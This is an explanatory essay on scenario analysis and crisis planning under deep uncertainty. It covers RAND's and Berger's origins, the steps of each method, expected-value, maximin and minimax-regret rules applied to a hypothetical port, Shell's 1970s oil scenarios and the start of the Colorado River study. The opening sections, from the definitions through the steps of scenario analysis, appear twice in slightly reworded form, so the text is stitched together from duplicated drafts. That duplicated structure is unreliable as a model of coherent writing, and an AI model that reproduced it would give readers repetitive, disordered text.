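# Scenario analysis and crisis planning as methods for strategy under deep uncertainty

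## What scenario analysis and crisis planning are

Scenario analysis and crisis planning are two ways of preparing for a future that nobody can forecast with confidence. In scenario analysis, people describe several ways the future could go and compare how their strategies would fare in each. In crisis planning, they decide before an emergency who will act, on what signal, and with what powers and resources, and then rehearse the plan. Military planners and oil companies were early users of scenarios. Climate scientists, health ministries and bank regulators now use one method or the other, and so do people who work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence.

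The managers of a hypothetical port on a low coast must decide soon whether to build a sea wall, and that decision depends on how high the sea will be in sixty years. This is a problem for scenario analysis. They must also know what to do on the night a storm surge comes over the quay, which is a problem for crisis planning.

### Deep uncertainty

Some uncertainty is fairly manageable because it is risk with known probabilities. An insurer that covers ten thousand warehouses does not know which will burn next year, but it can use decades of records to make a good estimate of how many will, and set a premium accordingly.

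Deep uncertainty exists when decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its outcomes are or how to value them. The definition goes back to *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* still uses much the same definition. The port faces all three problems. Scientists disagree about how quickly the polar ice sheets could break up. Those who share a model of the ice may still disagree about how much carbon dioxide the world will emit. And the shipping firms that want a dry quay value a four-metre wall differently from the people whose houses overlook the beach.

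The words "cannot agree" matter because most long-range decisions involve many parties, and Lempert and colleagues expect each of them to favour the probabilities that support the policy it already wanted. Even if one manager feels quite sure of her own probabilities, asking everyone for a number does not settle the argument, because the parties will dispute the numbers too.

The distinction is older than the term. *Techniques of Systems Analysis* (Kahn and Mann, 1957), a RAND memorandum for the US Air Force, separated "statistical" from "real" uncertainty. According to Fosbrook's *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (2017), statistical uncertainty covered random fluctuations, which analysts could calculate, while real uncertainty came from differing assumptions and objectives, which calculation could not resolve. One of the memorandum's examples of real uncertainty was the different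 value that people put on civilian and military lives, or on friendly, neutral and enemy ones.

In practice, a single decision involves both kinds. The port's planners know the timing of its tides to the minute and the frequency of its storms fairly well, but they know very little about the sea level in the 2080s.

### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast states what will happen, or how probable it is, in a way that someone can later score. "The sea at this gauge will be 30 centimetres higher in 2060" is a forecast. So is "there is a 70 percent chance that it will be at least 20 centimetres higher", though judging a forecaster who gives probabilities requires a series of such statements.

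Long-range forecasts have a poor record when checked. In 1964 T. J. Gordon and Olaf Helmer published an expert panel's views on the world of 1984, 2000 and beyond. Lempert and colleagues count seven of the panel's eight specific projections for 2000 as failures, including mining on the Moon and regional control of the weather. One panel's record is weak evidence against forecasting in general, and Lempert and colleagues grant that prediction works for well-defined problems and isolated systems. But the port's sixty-year question is not well defined, and it does not concern an isolated system.

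A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could go, used to test plans rather than to predict. Guivarch, Lempert and Trutnevyte (2017), in *Scenario techniques for energy and environmental research*, note that there is no universal definition, but the usual ones require a plausible account built on consistent assumptions about what drives events. According to Fosbrook, Herman Kahn, co-author of the 1957 memorandum, wanted a scenario to show how a situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. By that standard, "the sea rises by a metre" needs a sequence of events to become a scenario. For example, an ice shelf collapses in the 2040s, insurers then withdraw from the coast, the national government spends its flood money on the capital, and the port has to pay for its own defences. At every step,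 somebody could have acted differently. Even if these events never happen, the scenario is useful if it shows managers a weakness in their plan.

Scenarios therefore come in sets. *The Scenario Culture* (Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues, 2019) reports a common recommendation to use no more than three to five, because people lose track of more.

### Origins with Kahn and Berger

Kahn joined RAND in 1947 and became an expert in Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a probability by running a random process many times. According to Fosbrook, he grew wary of such calculations because they depended so heavily on their assumptions, and from the late 1950s RAND analysts were writing scenarios about future weapons and wars. According to Lempert and colleagues, Kahn took up the word "scenario" when the nearby Hollywood studios dropped it for "screenplay". In 1961 he left to start the Hudson Institute,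 which from 1964 offered companies its studies of the future for between $5,000 and $25,000. In France, meanwhile, the philosopher Gaston Berger revived the old word *prospective* in a 1957 article, according to Futuribles, a French foresight association, and his Centre d'études prospectives published a journal under that name. IWEPS's *Qu’entend-on par « attitude prospective » ?* gives his image of a car that goes faster and faster at night on an unknown road and so needs headlights that reach farther and farther. Berger's purpose differed from Kahn's. Guivarch and colleagues describe his scenarios as normative, meaning that they portrayed a future worth aiming at and served as a guide for public policy. He died in 1960, and Grand Lyon, the metropolitan authority of Lyon, dates the first formal French method for building scenarios to the late 1960s, at the state's regional planning agency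 DATAR, so Berger probably left more of an outlook than a procedure. Large companies also took up scenarios, most famously Royal Dutch Shell.

### The steps of scenario analysis

Practitioners divide the work differently, but many follow the sequence in Peter Schwartz's *The Art of the Long View*, which Lempert and colleagues summarise. It starts with the decision that the scenarios are meant to inform, stated as a question. "Should the port build a wall in the next five years, and of what kind?" is specific enough, but a group that starts with "the future of the coast" has nothing to test at the end. Some organisations publish general-purpose scenarios, as Britain's National Grid does for energy. Wheatcroft and colleagues point out that many users can share the cost of such scenarios, but that they fit any one user's question less well.

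The group then lists the outside factors that affect the decision and ranks them by how much they matter and how uncertain they are. A factor that ranks high on both is a critical uncertainty. For the port, sea level and the national government's willingness to pay are critical uncertainties. The town's population matters too, but it is fairly predictable over a decade or two, so it can change in much the same way in every scenario. The price of paint is uncertain but hardly matters. The group lists anything the port can decide for itself separately, as a strategy.

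The group builds its scenarios from the critical uncertainties. A common method is to take two of them and imagine two opposite outcomes for each, which gives four combinations. The group then gives each combination a name and a story, and checks that the events in the story could follow from one another. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did something similar for its emissions scenarios of 2000. It used six computer models to produce 40 scenarios and sorted them into four families by two contrasts, global integration versus regionalism and economic versus environmental priorities.

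Wheatcroft and colleagues adopt five conditions from work on climate risk: a scenario should be plausible, distinct from the others, consistent, relevant and challenging. They particularly stress consistency. If a green-minded party wins an election, carbon taxes and subsidies for renewable energy are likely to rise together, so a scenario that changes only one needs a reason. I suspect most groups find it harder to make scenarios challenging than to make them consistent.

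## What scenario analysis and crisis planning are

Scenario analysis and crisis planning are two ways of preparing for a future that nobody can forecast with confidence. In scenario analysis, people describe several possible futures and compare how different strategies would fare in each. In crisis planning, they decide before an emergency who will act, on what signal, and with what powers and resources, and then they rehearse the plan. Military planners and oil companies were early users of scenarios. Climate scientists, health ministries, bank regulators and people who work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence now use one method or the other.

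The managers of a hypothetical port on a low coast must decide soon whether to build a sea wall. They can use scenario analysis for this decision, which depends on how high the sea will be in sixty years. They also need crisis planning so that they know what to do when a storm surge comes over the quay.

### Deep uncertainty

Some uncertainty is risk with known probabilities, which is fairly easy to manage. An insurer that covers ten thousand warehouses does not know which of them will burn next year, but it can use decades of records to make a good estimate of how many will and set its premiums accordingly.

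Deep uncertainty is a situation in which decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely its outcomes are or how to value them. The definition goes back to *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* still defines the term in much the same way. The port faces all three problems. Scientists disagree about how quickly the polar ice sheets could break up. Even those who share a model of the ice may disagree about how much carbon dioxide the world will emit. Shipping firms that want a dry quay value a high wall differently from people whose houses overlook the beach.

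The words "cannot agree" matter here because most long-range decisions involve many parties. A single manager might feel sure of her own probabilities, but Lempert and colleagues expect each party to favour the probabilities that support the policy it already wanted. Asking everyone for probabilities then does not settle the argument, because the parties dispute those too.

The distinction is older than the term. In *Techniques of Systems Analysis*, a RAND memorandum for the US Air Force, Kahn and Mann (1957) separated "statistical" from "real" uncertainty. Fosbrook (2017) recounts in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* that statistical uncertainty covered random fluctuations, which analysts could calculate. Real uncertainty came from differing assumptions and objectives, which no amount of computing could resolve. One of the memorandum's examples was the different value that people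 put on civilian and military lives, or on friendly, neutral and enemy ones.

In practice, both kinds occur in the same decision. The port's planners know the tides to the minute and the frequency of storms fairly well, but they know very little about the sea level in the 2080s.

### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast states what will happen, or how probable it is, in a way that can be scored later. "The sea at this gauge will be 30 centimetres higher in 2060" is a forecast. So is "there is a 70 percent chance that it will be at least 20 centimetres higher", but judging a forecaster who gives probabilities requires many such statements.

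Long-range forecasts can look poor when someone scores them. In 1964 T. J. Gordon and Olaf Helmer published an expert panel's views on the world of 1984, 2000 and beyond. Lempert and colleagues count seven failures among the panel's eight specific projections for 2000, including mining on the Moon and regional control of the weather. One panel's bad record is not enough to condemn forecasting. Lempert and colleagues grant that prediction works for well-defined problems and isolated systems, but the port's sixty-year question is not well defined and does not concern an isolated system.

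A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could go, which people use to test plans rather than to make predictions. Guivarch, Lempert and Trutnevyte (2017), in *Scenario techniques for energy and environmental research*, note that no universal definition exists, though scenarios are usually defined as plausible accounts built on consistent assumptions about what drives events. According to Fosbrook, Herman Kahn, co-author of the 1957 memorandum, wanted a scenario to answer two questions: how might the situation come about, step by step, and what could each actor do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along? By that standard, "the sea rises by a metre" needs a sequence of events to become a scenario. For example, an ice shelf collapses in the 2040s, insurers then withdraw from the coast, the national government spends its flood money on the capital, and the port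 has to pay for its own defences. At most of those steps, somebody could have acted differently. A scenario that never comes true can still be useful if it helps managers find a flaw in their plan.

Scenarios therefore come in sets. In *The Scenario Culture*, Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues (2019) report a common recommendation to use no more than three to five scenarios, to avoid confusion.

### Origins with Kahn and Berger

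Kahn joined RAND in 1947 and became an expert in Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a probability by running a random process many times. According to Fosbrook, he grew wary of such calculations because the results depended so heavily on their assumptions, and from the late 1950s RAND analysts were writing scenarios about future weapons and wars. According to Lempert and colleagues, Kahn took up the word "scenario" when the nearby Hollywood studios switched to "screenplay". In 1961 he left to start the Hudson Institute, which from 1964 offered companies its studies of the future for between $5,000 and $25,000. In France, the philosopher Gaston Berger was working in parallel. According to Futuribles, a French foresight association, he revived the old word *prospective* in a 1957 article, and his Centre d'études prospectives published a journal under that name. IWEPS's *Qu’entend-on par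 « attitude prospective » ?* gives his image for the idea, a car that goes faster and faster at night on an unknown road and so needs headlights that reach farther and farther. Berger's purpose differed from Kahn's. Guivarch and colleagues describe Berger's scenarios as normative, meaning that they portrayed a desirable future to guide public policy. He died in 1960, probably leaving more an outlook than a procedure. Grand Lyon, the metropolitan authority of Lyon, dates the first formal French method for building scenarios to the late 1960s, at the state's regional planning agency DATAR. Large companies took up scenarios too, most famously Royal Dutch Shell.

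### The steps of scenario analysis

Many practitioners follow the sequence of the futurist Peter Schwartz, which Lempert and colleagues summarise, though others divide the work differently. It starts with the decision that the scenarios are meant to inform, such as whether a port should build a wall in the next five years, and of what kind. A group that starts with a topic like "the future of the coast" has nothing to test at the end. Some scenarios are general-purpose, such as those that Britain's National Grid publishes on energy. Wheatcroft and colleagues point out that reuse makes these cheaper, but that they fit any one user's question less well.

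The group then lists the outside factors that affect the decision and ranks them by importance and uncertainty. Factors that rank high on both are critical uncertainties. The town's population matters to the port but is fairly predictable over a decade or two, so it can follow much the same course in every scenario. The price of paint is uncertain but hardly matters. Sea level and the national government's willingness to pay are critical uncertainties. The group lists the port's own choices separately, as strategies.

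The group builds its scenarios from the critical uncertainties. Commonly, it takes two of them and imagines two opposite outcomes for each, which gives four combinations. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did something similar for its emissions scenarios of 2000. Its researchers used six computer models to produce 40 scenarios and sorted them into four families, each with its own storyline. The families differed in whether the world moved toward global integration or regionalism, and in whether it put economic or environmental priorities first. In Schwartz's sequence, the group also names each scenario and checks that its events could follow from one another.

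Wheatcroft and colleagues adopt five conditions from work on climate risk: a scenario should be plausible, distinct from the others, consistent, relevant and challenging. They particularly stress consistency. If a green-minded party wins an election, carbon taxes and renewable energy subsidies are likely to rise together, so a scenario that changes only one needs a reason. Committees may find it harder to make scenarios challenging. The UN's emissions scenarios needed consensus, and Lempert and colleagues note that none described a deeply unpleasant future. Outside experts can help, because planners working alone tend to write scenarios they already know they can handle.

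The group then assesses how each strategy would do in each scenario, which yields a table with strategies down the side and scenarios across the top. It is looking for a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well in many futures even if it is best in none. Lempert and colleagues think the traditional method is weakest at this step. They argue that a handful of scenarios will almost certainly miss the future that occurs, and that the method offers no systematic way to compare strategies. They propose using a computer to test the strategies in hundreds or even millions of scenarios.

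Finally, the group chooses signposts. A signpost is an observable sign, chosen in advance, that one future is becoming more likely, and a trigger is the level of a signpost at which a prepared action is due. For the port, the signpost could be the ten-year average at the tide gauge, and the trigger for adding to the wall could be 15 centimetres above today's average. The managers would have to base that figure on the building time. If an extra stage takes eight years to fund and build, the gauge has to reach the trigger at least eight years before the higher wall is needed. Without an agreed figure, the managers can put off the decision every year as the water rises.

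### The steps of crisis planning

Crisis planners start from a threat and describe it in enough detail to work out what they would need. For the port, this might be a storm surge on a spring tide that floods the fuel depot and cuts the only road. Wheatcroft and colleagues write that in disaster planning, experts often build the scenario and give it to the decision-makers, who work out its effects and suggest ways to reduce them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a project that models how a nuclear power reactor would behave in an accident.

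The planners then assign roles. One person must have the power to order an evacuation, another must shut the fuel lines, and each needs a deputy to cover absences. Next, the planners set triggers, which work over hours rather than the years used for the sea wall. For example, a forecast surge of more than 2.5 metres within the next 24 hours might oblige the harbour master to clear the quay. If the planners set that level too low, ships will put to sea unnecessarily several times a winter and the crews will stop taking the order seriously, but a level set too high will delay the order until the road is already under water.

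Resources are the pumps, radios, fuel and people that the roles require, along with permission to spend money outside office hours. It helps to check who else is counting on these resources, because four towns on the same coast may all plan to hire the same pumps.

The people with roles then rehearse, often in a table-top exercise, a discussion in which people play decision-makers facing an invented crisis that unfolds in stages. A facilitator describes the situation at six in the evening, the players explain what they would do, and the facilitator tells them what has happened by nine. The players only talk through their actions, which makes the exercise cheap but limits what they can learn. They may well discover that two officials each thought the other had the authority to close the road, but not that the pump doesn't start. RAND ran a related but more competitive game, which Peter deLeon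 described in a 1973 report. Two teams faced each other in a political or military crisis while a game manager set the scenarios. According to Wheatcroft and colleagues, the aim was to put people in unpredictable positions so that they practised making decisions.

After an exercise or a real emergency, someone writes an after-action report describing what happened and what to change. The planners then revise the roles, triggers and resources before they rehearse again.

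### Where the methods meet

Both methods use scenarios, but for different purposes. The port needs several scenarios to choose a strategy, and they must differ enough to expose each option's weak points. When planning for the surge, it needs only one scenario at a time, with enough detail for the harbour master to say which telephone she would pick up.

Each method also produces material for the other. Whatever the port builds, it will do badly in some possible future, which is a natural threat for the crisis planners to prepare for. Conversely, when a rehearsal shows that nobody can empty the fuel depot in 24 hours under any plan, the depot's location becomes a question of strategy. Futuribles describes a growing body of foresight work between the two methods, built on shock scenarios, whose probability varies but whose effects would be severe. These scenarios are meant to help organisations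 prevent such shocks where possible, and cope and recover when the usual measures no longer work.

### Three rules for choosing a strategy

Once the port has its table of strategies and futures, its choice depends on the rule it applies. Suppose it can build no wall, build a high wall now, or build a wall in stages as the sea rises. The payoffs below are invented and show the net benefit to the port in some common unit, such as tens of millions of pounds.

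| Strategy | Low rise | Middle rise | High rise | Expected value | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 10 | 0 | −20 | 8 | −20 | 24 |
| High wall | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.15 | 2 | 8 |
| Staged wall | 7 | 5 | 1 | 6.6 | 1 | 3 |

To find an expected value, the managers multiply each payoff by its probability and add up the results. Suppose they assign a 90 percent probability to a low rise and 5 percent to each of the others. Building no wall scores 0.90 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8. The staged wall scores 6.6 and the high wall 2.15, so the port would build no wall under this rule.

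Lempert and colleagues reject expected value for long-range policy, but accept that it is the only logically consistent basis for a decision when its assumptions hold. The managers must have probabilities they trust and a complete list of futures, and Wheatcroft and colleagues say such a list is often difficult to achieve with scenarios. The managers must also be willing to let gains in some futures offset a large loss in another. A company with two hundred ports can cover losses at some ports with gains at others, but a town with one port can't, because it will experience only one of the possible futures.

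If the probability of the middle rise stays at 5 percent and probability is moved from the low rise to the high one, the staged wall has the better expected value once the high rise passes about 11 percent. Two competent experts could easily differ by six percentage points in the probabilities they assign to sea levels in the 2080s, and the port's decision would then depend on which expert it had hired.

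A port that chooses by the best worst case finds the lowest figure in each row and picks the strategy where it is highest. Those figures are −20 for no wall, 2 for the high wall and 1 for the staged wall, so it builds the high wall. This rule needs no probabilities, but in effect it treats the worst outcome as the only one that counts, however unlikely. That makes sense when the worst outcome is ruin, but less so when choosing between the two walls. By building the high wall instead of the staged one, the port gives up 5 units in the low future and 2 in the middle one to gain 3 in the high one, and it would do so even if the sea were almost certain to rise very little.

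Regret measures how much worse a strategy does in a given future than the best strategy for that future. The best payoffs are 10 under a low rise, 5 under a middle rise and 4 under a high one. Subtracting each strategy's payoffs from these gives regrets of 0, 5 and 24 for no wall, 8, 2 and 0 for the high wall, and 3, 0 and 3 for the staged wall. Under minimax regret the port picks the strategy whose largest regret is smallest, so it builds the staged wall. This comes close to what Lempert and colleagues mean by robustness, which is performing reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures.

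Minimax regret needs no probabilities either, but the managers have to assume that a shortfall of 3 is equally bad in every future. Adding an option can also change which of the existing options they should choose under the rule. Suppose an engineer proposes moving the whole port inland, with payoffs of −10, −2 and 12. Nobody would choose this under any of the three rules, yet it raises the best payoff under a high rise from 4 to 12, which lifts the staged wall's largest regret to 11 and leaves the high wall's at 8. The port now builds the high wall, although neither wall's payoffs have changed. Anyone who uses the rule therefore has to be careful about which options go into the table.

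All three calculations require agreed payoffs, which the port may not have under deep uncertainty. The owners of the houses behind the beach, for example, might score the high wall at −5 in every column. The port could fill in the table separately for each party and look for a strategy that none of them finds terrible. The staged wall's payoffs also depend on somebody reading the tide gauge and building the next stage on time. If the port misses the trigger, it will face a high sea with a low wall, and its payoff could be closer to −20 than to 1.

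## Royal Dutch Shell and the oil shock of 1973

Arab oil producers imposed an embargo during the Yom Kippur War in the autumn of 1973, and the price of oil quadrupled. By then, planners at Royal Dutch Shell had spent several years writing scenarios, some of which included a supply crisis. Their work became the best-known model for scenario planning in business. Much of its fame comes from two 1985 articles by Pierre Wack, the French economist who directed Shell's business environment division from 1971 to 1981.

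Practitioners now call the method intuitive logics. Planners work out, mainly by judgement, how causes might lead to consequences, and present the results as a few detailed, plausible stories without saying how probable each is. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) calls this the standard scenario method and traces it to Kahn and Wack.

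### How Wack's team worked

From 1965 Shell used a planning system that covered the next six years and every stage of the business from the well to the petrol station. According to *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), the system assumed a future of "more of the same". Longer-range studies cast doubt on that assumption. One, which looked to the year 2000, concluded that the oil market would shift from a buyers' to a sellers' market, with sudden jumps in price. A dozen of Shell's largest companies and business sectors then looked 15 years ahead and reached much the same conclusion.

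Wack was working at Shell's French subsidiary, which tried out Kahn's approach by asking whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would keep the rules that favoured its national oil companies or open its market under European pressure. The two possible answers to each question gave four scenarios. Each suggested an obvious strategy, but the strategies conflicted, so the scenarios did little to help the managers choose one.

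The exercise did teach Wack to look for what he called predetermined elements, events that have already happened or almost certainly will, but whose consequences are still to come. In his example, anyone who knows that heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges can predict that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares several days later. Planners should separate such elements from the real uncertainties before they write scenarios.

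Shell produced its first scenarios for the whole group in 1971. In the first, oil demand kept growing as planned. In the second, producer governments tripled their tax on oil in 1975, when they renegotiated the Tehran agreement that set it. The third had slow economic growth, and in the fourth coal and nuclear power took business from oil. The scenarios were consistent and covered a wide range, but top management did nothing with them. Wack didn't think these managers were afraid of uncertainty, since they regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploratory drilling. But they had geological theory and similar rock formations to guide their drilling decisions, while the scenarios only presented uncertainties and gave them no way to exercise judgement.

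Shell's planners studied the countries that bought and sold oil, one at a time. Iran's reserves would last fewer and fewer years at the expected rates of production, so its government would do better to raise prices than to pump more. By the oil companies' reasoning, Saudi Arabia would pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but that would earn the Saudis more than they could usefully spend, and oil in the ground would keep its value better than money in a bank. The planners found no exporter with both large reserves and a large capacity to spend its oil income. Meanwhile, American natural gas production had stopped growing, and Japan's oil demand was rising by some 20 percent a year.

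The planners concluded that a squeeze on supply was predetermined, because the exporters had no good reason to pump as much as the importers would want. They were uncertain about when the squeeze would come, how far prices would rise and how governments would respond.

### Scenarios that challenge managers' assumptions

In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios in two families. In the A family, supply was disrupted around the renegotiation of the Tehran agreement in 1975, and prices rose substantially. In one version private companies dealt with the shortage, in another governments stepped in, and in the third nobody solved it.

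The B family of scenarios was meant to challenge the managers, most of whom expected to go on building refineries and ordering tankers. Its scenarios assumed that there would be enough oil and set out what that would require. One version required about ten years of low economic growth, just as a boom was starting. Another required what the planners called three miracles. Explorers would have to find very large reserves in every oil province at once, exporters would have to deplete their oil for money they could not use, and no war or accident could interrupt supply, because there would be no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each province a 30 percent chance of yielding enough. If those chances were independent, the chance that even three provinces would all yield enough was 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 percent. In the last version, the world muddled through, which Wack admitted he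 could not rationally justify.

The presentations persuaded top management, which extended scenario planning to the central offices and larger operating companies and decided to informally warn the governments of oil-consuming countries. The next level of managers also enjoyed the presentations, but Wack found in the following months that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them.

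By Wack's account, the planners dropped the B family of scenarios for 1973 and made the disruption their basic case. They compared Shell to a canoeist who hears rapids around the bend. They also added two "phantom" scenarios in which the crisis came 5 or 15 years late, roughly the times needed to bring a new facility into service and to pay it off. These let them measure how much Shell would regret preparing for a shock that did not arrive. They told oil production managers to expect to lose most of their concessions, and refiners to prepare for low growth. Wack concedes that the embargo itself convinced the remaining doubters.

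Planners still build scenarios to challenge managers' assumptions. In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues start from a "ghost scenario", the future that a company's current strategy takes for granted, which often nobody has written down. At Fazer, a Finnish food company, the planners interviewed senior managers and listed 15 such assumptions, many of them about raw materials. In one of the resulting scenarios, climate change badly damaged the crops that Fazer buys. Until then, the company had treated climate change mainly as a matter of cutting its own emissions.

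Leaders can also reject scenarios that challenge their assumptions too strongly. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study of NASA's Johnson Space Center, whose leaders in 2006 rejected scenarios built around commercial and international spaceflight. Many of them thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and the leaders wrote their own scenarios, in which the centre kept its traditional role. The centre later moved toward partnerships with industry, and the study credits the rejected scenarios with starting the discussion of those partnerships.

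### The two-axis version

Wack came to think six scenarios were far too many. His second article, *Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids* (1985), opens with a futurist whose six scenarios Wack had found "impenetrable". Crossing two critical uncertainties produces only four scenarios, but the result is essentially the grid that had disappointed Wack in France.

Ramirez and colleagues describe how Unum Limited, the British arm of an American employee-benefits insurer, settled on two uncertainties in early 2025. One was whether artificial intelligence would mainly replace jobs or mainly create skilled ones. The other was how far the government would intervene, especially in the labour market. The entries below are invented examples of what each combination could mean for such a firm.

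| | Little government intervention | Heavy government intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **AI mainly replaces jobs** | Employers shed staff, and fewer people have insurance through work | The state supports people without jobs, and public cover displaces private cover |
| **AI mainly creates skilled jobs** | Employers compete for scarce staff by offering generous benefits | Employment is high, but the law dictates what cover employers must buy |

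A plan to sell more generous policies to growing employers does well in the bottom-left future and poorly in the top-left one. In the bottom-right future, its success depends on the regulations, so the firm might want a simpler product that it could adapt. Unum's final set also had four scenarios, made up of its executives' ghost scenario and three that contradicted it.

The grid is easy to remember, but it shows only four combinations of outcomes. Unum's team had started with 15 topics, including the future of British healthcare, and if each could go only two ways, there would be 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. A topic left off the axes, such as healthcare, has to stay the same in every scenario or move in step with one of the axes, so a strategy that fails only when hospitals deteriorate may pass every test. The grid also leaves out middling outcomes, such as the moderate disruption from AI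 that Unum's executives expected.

The two axes may also not be independent, since mass unemployment would put pressure on any government to intervene. A grid of end states gives no dates, and an insurer would care a lot whether the jobs were lost in 2028 or 2038. Some groups combine more than two uncertainties, as the British government did in its AI scenarios for 2030.

### Whether the scenarios helped Shell

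Michael Jefferson joined Shell's scenario team just after the shock and became the company's chief economist in January 1974. In *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, Jefferson (2022) is much less impressed with the scenarios than Wack. A Shell planning paper of January 1971 had no case in which oil cost more than $2.75 a barrel by 1975. Two years later, the highest price in any of the team's scenarios was $6.15. Jefferson recalls that he had privately guessed $10 to $12 and that events proved him right.

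Jefferson also dates the "rapids" to a scenario book of October 1974, a year after the embargo, and credits the term to a colleague, Gareth Price. Wack puts the rapids in 1973, and a strategy+business profile of Wack gives 1975. The date matters because a scenario written after the embargo could not have warned of it. Earlier documents mostly support Wack, however. Jefferson himself quotes the scenario book of January 1973, in which sudden changes in oil price and availability come before 1980 in all three A scenarios. Shell's planners foresaw a disruption, but they expected it about two years later than it came and far underestimated the price.

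It is harder to show what Shell did differently. Wack says that the company gave its national businesses more independence, because the shock would affect each country differently, and that this helped it adjust faster. Jefferson remembers the scenarios mainly as a restraint on heavy investment in refining and chemicals. In 1975, for example, he persuaded the chemicals planners that an apparent recovery was only customers rebuilding their stocks. His most concrete example of an early scenario leading to a decision is an investment that failed. The 1971 scenarios included a future with much more coal and nuclear power, and in 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a gas-cooled reactor design. Shell later concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably, and Gulf bought out Shell's share in 1981. Jimmy Davidson, who had run group planning, said that the planners'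 work "resulted directly" in Shell's coal and nuclear investments.

By Jefferson's account, the scenario team handled the next oil shock less well. He had a hunch in 1976 that Iran's Shah would fall, and only one colleague on the team supported him. He accuses Wack and his fellow planner Ted Newland of incurable optimism about the Middle East, and of preparing too late for the collapse in oil prices that followed. The editors' introduction to Wack's first article gives a more favorable account, in which Shell sold its surplus oil in 1981, before the glut, while its rivals were stockpiling. Jefferson's history vindicates his own warnings, so he is not a neutral source, but he cites internal documents, with dates, for much of it.

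Historians also disagree about how much the scenarios affected Shell. Fosbrook doubts that they changed its operating strategy and regards the method as more a product of business schools than of business history. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, welcomes this scepticism but thinks it goes too far, because Wack's papers show that his work did influence the company. Turnbull's own evidence is mostly about the British government. In 1973 Shell's planners urged consuming countries to waste less oil, partly to weaken the producers' position and the case for nationalisation. That advice was also in Shell's interest. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, similarly sees the scenarios as a way for Shell to promote a future with a large place for multinational oil companies. The archives she used contain almost nothing on the climatic effects of burning oil until the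 late 1980s, which is striking because the method is meant to bring up unwelcome futures.

Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, two of whom worked for Shell, make the financial case for scenario planning in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005). They write that the oil-shock scenario let Shell respond quickly to the embargo and lifted its margins to the top of its peer group. Shell's market value was 35 percent below Exxon's in 1970 and 25 percent above it by the end of 1994.

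This is weak evidence for scenarios. Many things can change the relative value of two oil companies over 24 years, and we can't know how Shell would have done with its old planning system. Andersson notes that the rise in the oil price also brought very large profits to oil companies in general. Companies could also worry about supply without Shell's scenarios. BP foresaw a constraint in a 1967 study, and Turnbull finds that other oil companies also warned governments. Firms that wrote scenarios and then did badly have less reason to publicise them, so Shell's case probably reached business schools partly because Shell did well. Studies that compare many companies' foresight with their performance are a better test, though they also have problems.

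Cornelius and colleagues credit Shell's scenario planners with anticipating the oil-price fall of the mid-1980s and the collapse of the Soviet Union, but concede that the planners underestimated China's rise, the backlash against globalisation and the new scale of terrorism. The successes also need to be treated with care, because a company that writes at least two new scenarios every three years will have at least 20 after three decades, and some of them will resemble what happened.

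### Shell's later scenarios

Shell kept the method but changed how it was used. By 2005, according to Cornelius and colleagues, anyone proposing an investment had to show that it would hold up under both the global scenarios and a narrower one written for the country or project. They might have to consider whether a sudden change in regulation would make the project obsolete. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, judge that Shell's later scenarios had a far deeper impact than the famous early ones, though they were perhaps less farsighted. Senior leaders took more ownership of them, and Shell trained its staff and redesigned its whole planning system to use them.

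Shell now builds its scenarios with data and models and publishes them for leaders to use in considering events that may be only remote possibilities. But a public document can't easily challenge the private assumptions of one group of managers, as Wack's B family of scenarios did. To challenge those assumptions, a company still needs scenarios written for the people who will make the decision.

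## The Colorado River study: testing plans against thousands of futures

Wack thought six scenarios were too many for Shell's managers to use, but a set small enough for them can easily leave out the future in which a plan fails. In Robust Decision Making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed at RAND to address this problem, a computer tests a plan against thousands of futures, and people study a short description of those in which the plan fails. One of the method's largest applications is a study of the Colorado River, which the US Bureau of Reclamation, a federal water agency, carried out with seven states between 2010 and 2012.

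According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* (2012), almost 40 million people get some or all of their municipal water from the river and its tributaries. The same water irrigates nearly 5.5 million acres, which produce some 15 percent of the nation's crops. The river's users are legally entitled to more water than it carries. A 1922 compact gave the Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada) 7.5 million acre-feet a year each, and a 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 million. An acre-foot, about 1,230 cubic metres, covers an acre to a depth of one foot. These shares add up to 16.5 million acre-feet, but the natural flow from 1906 to 2011 averaged about 16.4 million, and the reservoirs lose some of that to evaporation. The Upper Basin has never used its full share, which has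 hidden much of the shortfall.

### Running the analysis backward

The method grew out of an argument at RAND about what an unreliable model is good for. In the early 1980s, RAND was building elaborate computer simulations of combat. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in April 1982 and a British fleet set sail, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war before the fleet arrived. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction, and the sceptics wondered what such insight was worth.

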